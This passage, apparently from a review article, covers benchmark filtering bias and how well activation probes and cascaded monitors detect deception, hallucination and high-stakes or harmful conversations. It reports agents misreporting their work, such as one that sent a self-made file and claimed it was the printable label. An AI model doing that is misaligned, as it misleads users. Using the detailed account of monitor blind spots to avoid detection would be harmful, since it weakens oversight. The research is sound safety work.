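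Scoring a new set of answers reduces the penalty but doesn't eliminate it. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with detailed documentation and one with a short instruction. When panels of eight models voted with their answers to the detailed format, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the short format. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, and with the formats swapped, the loss on the format not used for voting was always about a third as large. Most of the penalty therefore comes from failures that a model doesn't repeat when the prompt changes. The own-vote proof doesn't apply to the new answers, so a member could gain, but on average members still lost.

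### Relatives of the panel

Models from the same family tend to fail on the same questions, so a vote can also lower the scores of models that didn't take part. Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel on BigCodeBench. The first had four members from one family, and the second replaced three of those four with models from other families that solved about as many tasks. The family's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on questions chosen by the first kind of panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The loss was statistically clear for six of the seven families tested, but under one point for each of them.

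Models from the same families as those on the panel also scored lower on M-GATE. Burkert and colleagues, who built the benchmark, measured this effect by rescoring the models on sentences that had qualified without a vote from a given family. Relative to other models, Meta's family gained 0.11 in Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The DeepSeek and xAI families gained 0.07 each. These differences are large, since the best model scores only 0.36. Two newer Grok models from xAI showed the same penalty, although the only xAI model on the panel was Grok 4.1 Fast.

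Google and OpenAI also had one panel member each, but their families' scores barely changed (+0.02 and −0.01). Since these two families lead the ranking, the panel's composition probably had little effect on the top places. Burkert and colleagues deliberately kept the strongest models off the panel. They warn that the scores of the five panel members, which are near the bottom of the ranking, are biased.

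### Rankings that survive filtering

A penalty changes the order of two models only if it is larger than the gap between their scores. Li compared model rankings on three published subsets of coding benchmarks with rankings on the full benchmarks. Only BigCodeBench-Hard was selected using models' results. SWE-bench Lite was restricted to certain kinds of task, and human reviewers chose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many pairs of models switched order, and how many would switch in 95% of random subsets of the same size.

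| Subset | Tasks kept | Pairs of models | Pairs that switched | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |

All three counts are within the range for random subsets. Li counted a reversal as established only if one model was clearly better on the full benchmark and the other clearly better on the subset, after correcting for the number of pairs. Li found no established reversals on any of the three.

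This is weak evidence that the BigCodeBench-Hard filter left the order unchanged. A score of 30% on 148 tasks has a standard error of almost four points, so the test could have missed many real reversals. The 935 switches are also near the top of the range expected by chance. A user should expect about 8% of pairs to change order on the hard subset, mainly because it is small.

In a larger test, Li compared 75 systems on the full MMLU and on the 6,580 of its questions that are still in MMLU-Pro. Five of the systems had been on the panel of models that filtered the questions, and the other 70 were not derived from any panel member. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 switched order between the two sets, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets with the same number of questions in each subject.

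Most of these switches involved systems that scored close to chance. The 31 weakest systems outside the panel scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, and guessing gives 25%. Their order on those questions is mostly noise, which supports Phang and colleagues' second reading. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs switched, within the random range of 1 to 8. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results. None of the 261 switches was an established reversal.

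When Li added 79 systems derived from panel members, the results changed to 36 established reversals among 11,781 pairs. In every reversal, the system that fell behind descended from Llama 2, the family with four of the eight votes.

Filtering makes questions harder, which might change how systems rank regardless of which models vote. To control for this, Li drew random subsets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the positions of the correct answers. On the kept questions, descendants of the smallest Llama 2 model switched order with unrelated systems in 315 of 770 pairs, compared with 34 to 44 in the matched subsets. Among unrelated systems that scored above chance, 3 of 241 pairs switched, which is within the range for the matched subsets.

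This strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the filter put Llama 2's descendants at a disadvantage. The panel's votes are not public, and experts removed more questions after the vote, so Li couldn't separate the effects of the two steps. The matched subsets were also up to about two points easier than the real one.

The five panel members scored 1.68 points lower on the kept questions than expected from their overall accuracy, judging by similar systems. The results ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to a gain of 1.06 for Yi-6B. A gain was possible because Li scored a different set of answers from those used in the vote.

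### Wider gaps without more evidence

Hard subsets can make small differences look large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests systems on 642 programming tasks and reports a separate score for 51 hard ones, which its builders chose using model failures and expert review. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini are tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini solves 30. This 16-task difference is 2.5 percentage points on the whole benchmark and 31 points on the hard subset.

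If the builders chose the hard subset using failures by the systems in the comparison, the tie on the other tasks is not surprising, because removing a system's failures leaves mostly successes. Speed may also explain part of the gap, since 13 of Gemini's failed runs reached the 50-minute time limit.

Removing questions that both systems solve, or that neither solves, adds no evidence about which is better. The difference in the number of correct answers stays the same, but any gap in accuracy grows because that difference is divided by a smaller total. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the questions that exactly one system solves, so this filtering doesn't change its p-value.

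Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied this test to the 30 best submissions on SWE-bench Verified. The top ten all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail another 51, which leaves 164 that can distinguish them. On this test, no submission differed significantly from the next one down. Li recounts that rescoring the submissions on tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solve spread the scores further apart, but adjacent submissions still didn't differ significantly.

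The choice of questions can also decide close comparisons when difficulty stays the same. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions on which model families differ least after adjusting for general ability. They chose these questions using models from half of the publishers, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same, and then scored models from the other half.

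On five benchmarks, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 with the old ones, where 1 means an identical order. But many pairs of models from different families had originally scored within one percentage point of each other. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs switched order, which was 17 to 29 points more than with random subsets. On the fifth, they switched no more often than with random subsets. A high correlation for the whole ranking is therefore little help to someone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores.

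### What a hard benchmark should disclose

When a panel of models filters a benchmark, the choice of models is part of the selection rule. Li recommends that builders name the panel's members and their families, publish the voting rule and how it handles ties, and keep each member's result on every candidate question. Anyone with those results could repeat the filtering without a given model or family and see whether a comparison changes. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues name the eight models and the rule, but nobody can repeat the filtering this way without each model's votes.

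Anyone who reports scores should mark the models that voted and their relatives, and list them separately from the rest. They should also say whether the scored answers are the same ones used as votes, because if they are, the direction of the bias is certain. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering models to measure how difficult a benchmark is.

The experiments also support reporting the score on the unfiltered questions, the number of questions and the score expected from guessing, which make a score on the hard questions easier to interpret. Where several people labelled each question, builders should report how often they agreed on the questions that remained after filtering.

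Changing the panel solves only part of the problem. A larger panel reduces the penalty a model gets from its own vote, but in Li's experiments it didn't reduce the extra penalty from related models, because larger random panels contained more of them. Zheng and Yang chose questions using models from one group of publishers and tested models from another, which prevents a model from helping to choose the questions it is tested on. This may not remove the influence of related models, since different publishers often release models built on the same base. Spreading the votes across model families reduced the penalty for the family that had dominated the panel, but Li didn't test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate.

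## Laboratory tests of probes on hard cases

Researchers can make a probe test hard without using any model's votes or scores. They usually train the probe on one kind of text and test it on another that they expect to be harder. The difficulty depends on where the labels come from, which negatives the probe must distinguish from the positives, how far the test data differ from the training data, and how many false alarms the threshold allows.

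### How a probe is trained and tested

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception and two other behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. For deception, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.
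2. Present each statement twice as the model's answer, once after an instruction describing an honest assistant and once after an instruction describing a deceptive one.
3. Run both versions through the model and save the activations on the words of the answer, at one layer.
4. Use 80% of the statements to find weights that separate the deceptive versions from the honest ones.
5. Score the remaining 20%, then score examples from other sources.

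They found the weights in two ways. One was logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. The other was the difference of means,

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the positives and μ⁻ the average activation of the negatives. They also varied whether the probe used only the last token of the answer, all tokens equally, or a weighting learned in training.

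Their probes for sycophancy show how much the choice of negatives matters. A positive is an answer that agrees with a user's false claim. Imagine a probe that detects agreement and nothing else. If all the negatives corrected a false claim, its AUROC would be 1. If all the negatives agreed with a true claim, it would be 0.5, because every pair would tie. Bajwa and Poesio mixed the two, with agreement in 29% of the negatives, so the imaginary probe would score

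0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × ½ = 0.855

Bajwa and Poesio's real probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out statements, so the probes detected something beyond agreement. On arithmetic claims, which were not in the training data, they scored 0.80 to 0.88. If the mix of negatives was similar there, agreement alone could explain most of that result. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge they did not check for this shortcut.

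### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

An early design defined difficulty separately from the probe. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These were trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high.

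Mallen and Belrose ranked the questions in each set by difficulty, measured for arithmetic by the size of the smaller number. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. A good probe would still find the correct answer in the activations when the model gave Bob's wrong one.

| Source of the answer on hard questions | Average AUROC for the correct answer |
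|---|---|
| Model's output in Alice's prompts | 0.80 |
| Model's output in Bob's prompts | 0.59 |
| Difference-of-means probe in Bob's prompts | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression probe in Bob's prompts | 0.70 |

The 0.80 is a rough ceiling, because a probe can hardly extract an answer the model doesn't encode. The best probe recovered about three quarters of the model's above-chance performance in Alice's prompts. On addition, its AUROC was 0.72, while the model's output in Bob's prompts scored 0.30. The results varied widely between subjects, from 0.91 on science questions to 0.54 on modular arithmetic, where the model scored only 0.59 even in Alice's prompts.

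The increase in difficulty seems to have caused little of the drop in performance. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions did almost as well on her hard questions as probes trained on all her questions.

These models had at most 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, but the design remains useful because it tests every probe on the same hard quarter, so it doesn't penalise a probe for its own uncertainty. The design's weakness is its definition of difficulty. Mallen and Belrose note that difficulty has no accepted definition and that many intuitive measures of it correlate poorly with one another.

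### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on two sets of examples from other sources. AI Liar has 27 scenarios in which the same prewritten answer is honest in one context and deceptive in another. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. Roleplaying has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer.

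| Probe | AUROC: held-out statements | AUROC: AI Liar | AUROC: Roleplaying | AUROC: both shifted sets (95% interval) | TPR at 1% FPR: both shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 (0.66–0.73) | 3.3% |
| Difference of means, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 (0.64–0.72) | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 (0.53–0.61) | 2.3% |
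| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 (0.69–0.76) | 7.5% |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 (0.65–0.72) | 5.5% |

The combined figures mostly reflect Roleplaying, which supplies 93% of the examples. The best probe caught about 30 of the 398 deceptive answers, and the exact 95% interval for its detection rate is roughly 5% to 11%. That interval treats the threshold as fixed, but an FPR of 1% allows only three false alarms among 398 honest answers, so a few high-scoring honest answers determine the threshold.

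Even these catch rates depend on having labelled examples of the new kind to set the threshold. Bajwa and Poesio point out that thresholds aren't comparable between familiar and shifted data, so an operator who kept the old threshold could get a very different false-alarm rate.

The probes may do well on AI Liar because it resembles their training data. In both datasets, the same answer can be honest or deceptive depending on the context. Activations on the answer also reflect the preceding text, so a probe could succeed by detecting an instruction or a motive to deceive. This would not help in Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers follow the same prompt.

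Their probes for high-stakes situations deteriorated similarly. With a learned weighting, the AUROC fell from 0.996 on held-out prompts to 0.755 on 2,984 real conversations, and the TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 94.4% to 7.3%.

Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their model was too small. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying for a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. But size may explain only part of the difference. In the direct comparison that Bajwa and Poesio cite, high-stakes probes scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.706 and 0.964.

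A probe can also rank an unfamiliar kind of lie the wrong way round. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on data that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. These are the results for logistic regression on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, about two thirds of the way through its layers:

| Kind of deception | AUROC |
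|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the honest answer scores higher than the deceptive one in 87% of pairs. Reversing the scores would raise this AUROC to 0.87 but lower the one in the top row from 0.84 to 0.16. An operator would need labelled examples of each kind of lie to know whether a high score indicates deception or honesty.

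Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of deception in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned something else, such as giving higher scores to answers with confident detail, which denials of knowledge lack. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance, but they cite an AUROC of 0.12 for another model on the same kind of denial, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

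The activations do seem to contain a usable signal. A probe trained on half of these denials scored 0.95 on the other half. The probe was applied to activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, so its score isn't exactly comparable with 0.13.

### A high AUROC with few catches

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning purchases and sorting email. They added pressures to the tasks, including corrupted files and conflicting orders from an authority. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that instead and told the user it had sent the printable label.

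A language model judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 tasks with such claims and 295 without. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold by the share of harmless turns (single steps of the agent's work) that would raise a false alarm.

| False alarms per harmless turn | Deceptive tasks caught | Exact 95% interval |
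|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 8% to 35% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 40% to 73% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91% to 100% |

The AUROC can be high while the catch rate is low because false positive rates below 2% contribute at most 0.02 to the AUROC. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 2% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98.

The table counts false alarms by turn and catches by task. The agents took 16 turns on average, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would affect 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, of harmless tasks. The AUROC rules that out. It implies that a deceptive task is outranked by only 2.1% of harmless ones on average. At the strictest threshold, 30 of the 37 deceptive tasks raise no alarm, and every harmless task that does raise one outranks all 30. If f is the share of harmless tasks with a false alarm, then

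f × 30/37 ≤ 2.1%

so f is at most 2.6%. The same calculation gives a limit of 4.9% at the middle threshold. The false alarms therefore either cluster in a few tasks or come from turns outside this test set. These rates may be tolerable if the probe only decides which tasks get a more careful check, but a probe working alone at the strictest threshold would miss about four deceptive tasks in five.

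Zhang and colleagues also combined this probe with two others, one for concealment and one for evasive wording. The combination had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 14 of 39 deceptive tasks at a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn. The test had only two more positives than before, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the added probes detect those behaviours.

The agents that had deceived their users were Gemini models. The researchers ran the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The result is therefore evidence that one model's activations can help to recognise a misleading report by another. It doesn't show that a deceptive model's own activations reveal its deception.

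### Cases that nobody can label

The judge in *AgentDecept* labels a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended. Many safety researchers, however, want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by creating a false belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector for this, because each label depends on what the model believes and wants.

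One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned reflex. One analogy is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could check whether it changes its behaviour when the owner is sceptical. The same uncertainty applies to the quirky models, whose wrong answers may be a trained response to the name Bob.

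Role-play is another difficulty. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must tell the president whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but its answer described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novel would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher. An author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool anyone, so the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone either. The same doubt applies to the labels in Roleplaying.

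A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept to that identity even when questioned. They think Gemini may have come to believe the prompt, in which case calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

If evaluators keep only clear examples, they measure performance on cases that are easy to label and may leave out the hardest ones for the detector. *AgentDecept* shows how much the unclear cases could matter, even when the label ignores intent. The judge found deception in 7 of 405 tasks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or 1.7%, and reached no verdict on another 72. Depending on those 72, the rate over all 477 tasks could be from 1.5% to 16.6%.

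Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around the problem:

- Researchers could try to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such examples are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is unclear how to label fiction.
- They could rely on models that write down an intention to deceive while reasoning. This gives clear positives, but deception that a model doesn't write down gets labelled as honest. A probe might also learn to recognise the written plan.
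- They could train models to deceive. The researchers then know what they trained, but not whether the model is pursuing a goal or following a habit.
- They could collect deception that occurs in ordinary use. These cases are less artificial, but someone still has to work out what the model believed and intended.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on complex ones. Checking this requires labelled complex lies, and the results of Moustafa and colleagues show how badly a probe can transfer between kinds of lie.

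A detector of false statements would also miss some deception. In one *AgentDecept* task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs, gave up on the removals and reported only the additions. The report could mislead the user without containing a false sentence.

None of the five provides reliable labels for strategic deception in general. Written intentions are probably the best source of positive examples in current models, and Smith and colleagues accept them as such. For other cases, they suggest experiments like the one with the dog, which change what the model believes about its situation and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly. These experiments would take more work per example than having a judge read a transcript.

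Their argument shows that a good score on instructed or role-played lies is weak evidence that existing probes detect strategic deception, but not that those probes fail to detect it.

### Checks for shortcuts

Even when the labels are correct, a probe can succeed by using a clue that happens to correlate with them in the test data. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such clues in tests of 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. The same checks apply to deception probes.

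The simplest check on a probe is to compare it with a baseline that reads only text. In HaluEval, a popular benchmark, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A measure of how similar the two answers' wording is had an AUROC of 0.98 without using activations. In the same study, the researchers' probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change between layers, scored 0.96. DRIFT may have used more than wording, but its score on this benchmark can't show that it did.

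Beating the text baseline is better evidence, and DRIFT did so on the benchmark HaluBench, scoring 0.915 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.938) against the baseline's 0.77. The strength of this evidence depends on the strength of the baseline. This one compares vocabulary, and a classifier that used the text's meaning might have closed the gap.

A more direct check is to remove the clue. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The new answers differ in other ways too, so the missing clue may not explain the whole drop. But 0.62 is the more relevant figure for a monitor, which isn't given the correct answer.

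Shuffling the labels can reveal errors in the procedure, such as testing a probe on its training examples. Researchers assign the labels to the examples at random and repeat the analysis. The AUROC should then be about 0.5, and a higher value would point to an error. But shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and any shortcut, so a probe that relies entirely on a shortcut will pass.

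On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DRIFT's AUROC was 0.729 with the real labels and averaged 0.502 with shuffled ones, so it easily passed the shuffled-label check. But the text baseline scored 0.69, which left DRIFT a lead of only 0.04. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a lead of less than 0.05 as a warning sign.

Text baselines can also perform nearly as well as probes that predict whether a model has solved a maths problem. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared such a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the written solution, such as its number of sentences and how often it backtracked. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and the classifier 0.77. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05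 that the researchers had required in advance.

An even simpler baseline matched their probes at finding the step where a solution went irreparably wrong. It used only the solution's length and always guessed a step near the end. On 2,289 failed solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its guess was within two steps of the correct step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this task averaged 46.3% and did not beat the baseline in any of ten runs.

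### Failures that a probe tends to miss

Subhnil and colleagues also measured which kinds of wrong solution the correctness probe missed. They defined the kinds without using the probe. From many points in each wrong solution, they had the model continue several times, usually 8 or 16, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. They then sorted the solutions into three groups:

- Beyond reach: the success rate was never above 10%, even from the start.
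- Fatal step: the rate was above 10% at first, then fell to 10% or less and stayed there.
- Near miss: the rate was still above 10% at the last point they tested.

They counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4-billion model (95% interval) | Missed, 8-billion model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reach | 71.7% (70.6–72.9) | 79.7% (78.5–80.8) |
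| Fatal step | 71.4% (70.3–72.4) | 81.5% (80.5–82.4) |
| Near miss | 49.0% (46.0–52.1) | 46.6% (44.2–49.0) |

The high miss rates partly reflect the threshold. Only about 17% of the larger model's solutions were wrong, so a calibrated probe will rarely estimate the chance of a correct answer at below 50%. The difference between the groups is more worrying, because the probe was best at catching failures that another attempt might fix. Near misses made up only 9% of the larger model's wrong solutions in the test.

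Some of the difference could come from the problems themselves. The probe still missed fatal steps more often than near misses after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, solution length, answer position and initial success rate. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model (95% interval 10.4 to 14.3) and 3.7 for the smaller one (1.2 to 6.4). The researchers had decided in advance to count only a gap above 8 points as an effect.

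The result for the smaller model depended on how the researchers split the data into training and test sets. Most problems had four solutions. When they split the data by solution, 97.6% of the test solutions shared a problem with a training solution, and the adjusted gap was 8.5 points. Splitting by problem reduced the gap to 3.7 points, below their minimum.

The activations contain information that could reverse the pattern. For the larger model, the original probe rated a fatal-step solution as more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of pairs. A second probe, which used the same activations but was trained on the success rates of the continuations, did so in only 40%. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the new labels may not be the only cause. The success rates also define the groups, so the second probe was in effect trained to rank near misses higher.

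## Tests of systems that pass uncertain cases to a second detector

A probe that misses too many cases at a low false-alarm rate may still be good enough to decide which inputs to pass to a second detector that needs more compute. This arrangement is called a cascade. Whether the second detector is worth running depends on how well it performs on the inputs it receives, and few published tests measure this directly.

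### How two thresholds divide the work

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the first detector's score s:

- If s ≤ τ₁, the answer is "no".
- If s lies between τ₁ and τ₂, the second detector decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the answer is "yes".

With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the four-score detector from the first section passes the 40 inputs that score 0.50 to the second detector and classifies the other 960 itself. Suppose the first detector costs $0.0001 per input and the second costs $0.01. Running the second detector on all 1,000 inputs would cost $10. The cascade costs $0.50, with $0.10 for the first detector and $0.40 for the second.

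The first detector alone makes 44 errors, 20 of them on the inputs it would pass on. If the second detector makes only 4 errors on those inputs, the cascade makes 28. Even a perfect second detector would leave 24 errors, including 17 positives with scores of 0.10 or less that the first detector doesn't pass on. Also passing on the 90 inputs with a score of 0.10 would cost another $0.90, and would reduce errors only if the second detector made fewer than the 9 errors the first makes on them.

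Let f be the share of inputs that the first detector passes on. If the second detector's answer replaces the first's on those inputs, then

error of first detector alone − error of cascade = f × (first detector's error on routed inputs − second detector's error on routed inputs)

In the example, this is 0.04 × (50% − 10%), or 1.6 percentage points. The cascade also beats the second detector alone if the first makes fewer errors than the second would on the inputs the first keeps. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a cascade often did slightly better than its stronger detector. They suggest this happened because the two detectors' errors were uncorrelated, so the weaker one removed many inputs that would have set off false alarms in the stronger one.

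They calculate the cost per input as

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two detectors. They measure f on harmless inputs only, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. It follows that the second stage is the larger expense once one of its examinations costs more than 1/f runs of the first. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious web requests, puts this point at 20 runs when the first stage passes on 5% of traffic and at 100 runs when it passes on 1%.

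The first stage can also use more compute than the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades that Anthropic built to screen conversations with its Claude models. In the earlier one, the first detector needed about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second detector on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The later system's first stage is a probe that needs almost no compute, and it passes on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold saving the paper reports.

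### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested cascades on conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on 6,461 examples from six other sources, including medical reports, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

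The best kinds of probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these sources, compared with more than 0.99 on artificial test data. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. But at an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Among 10,000 conversations of which 100 were high-stakes, that probe would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor the language model would be adequate as the only monitor if false alarms directly affected users. They propose using the probe as a first filter, where an FPR of 20% to 40% could be acceptable.

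Their cascade works as follows:

1. Score every conversation with the probe and rank the scores.
2. Select the k% of conversations closest to the median rank. With k = 10, these lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles.
3. Score the selected conversations with a language model too, and use the average of the two scores.
4. Keep the probe's score for the rest.

They chose the median rather than a score of 0.5 because the probe was imperfectly calibrated and usually underestimated the stakes. They also tried selecting the cases with the highest or lowest scores, and using the maximum of the two scores or the language model's score alone instead of the average. Selecting cases around the median and averaging the two scores worked most consistently.

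Routing 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the same mean AUROC as running that model on all of them. Some second-stage models that were weaker than the probe still improved the result, which suggests that their errors differed from the probe's. But a cascade with a prompted 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did much worse than the probe alone. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

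### What the routed conversations contained

GPT-4o labelled the test conversations by rating their stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations with stakes of 4 to 7 and those with low confidence. (The paper gives the confidence cut-off as 8 in one place and 6 in another.) They then balanced each set so that half the conversations were high-stakes.

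As a result, the conversations passed to the second detector are ones that the probe scored as uncertain but GPT-4o labeled clearly. In ordinary use, GPT-4o would also rate many of the conversations with middling probe scores as ambiguous, and these might be equally hard for a second language model to classify. Even after the filtering, two human annotators gave the same high or low label only 78% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time.

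Balancing the classes also affects which conversations are near the median. The median falls roughly where the classes overlap when half of the test set is high-stakes, but among the ordinary conversations when high-stakes ones are rare. Suppose each class's scores follow a bell curve and the AUROC is 0.916, the probe's mean. In a balanced set, the middle 10% of scores contains 10% of the high-stakes conversations. If only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the middle 10% contains 1.6% of the high-stakes ones, and about one routed conversation in 600 is high-stakes. Routing the highest 10% instead would pass on about 74% of the high-stakes conversations. The advantage of median routing in this study may depend on the balanced classes.

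McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend
 choosing conversations with probe scores near the median for the second detector in a deployed system. They explain that a real monitor would use a high-stakes label to decide what needs further checks, so it would send the second detector the conversations that the probe flags.

The paper reports the cascade's AUROC on whole test sets, but not how either detector performs on the routed conversations. It also has no control that routes the same number of conversations at random, which matters because averaging two scores can help on any input. With the two independent detectors from earlier, each with an AUROC of 0.856, averaging scores on a random 40% of inputs raises the AUROC to 0.884, while averaging on the 40% where the first detector is least certain raises it to about 0.90. Random routing would therefore produce about two thirds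 of the gain in this example. The published curves show that averaging with a second model often helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing uncertain conversations.

### The Gemini cascade

For their cyberattack cascade, Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the first stage and a Gemini model with a prompt as the second. They compare detectors by a weighted error, an average over nine test sets that uses the weights given earlier: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. An earlier version of the measure gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The researchers raised it because detectors tuned to the old weights missed too many. The probe they selected had missed 39% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They publish the results for both versions:

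| Detector | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: short hard negatives | Weighted error | Weighted error with old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 2.21% | 0.94% |

The probe is the best of the three with the old weights and the worst with the new ones, so the ranking depends on how bad one considers a missed attack to be.

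The short hard negatives are a fixed subset, so they allow a fairer comparison than a score band would. Flash raised about twice as many false alarms on them as the probe did. However, the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 149 requests, on which the probe raised 10 false alarms and Flash raised 21. The exact 95% intervals for the false alarm rates would then overlap, at 3% to 12% for the probe and 9% to 21% for Flash.

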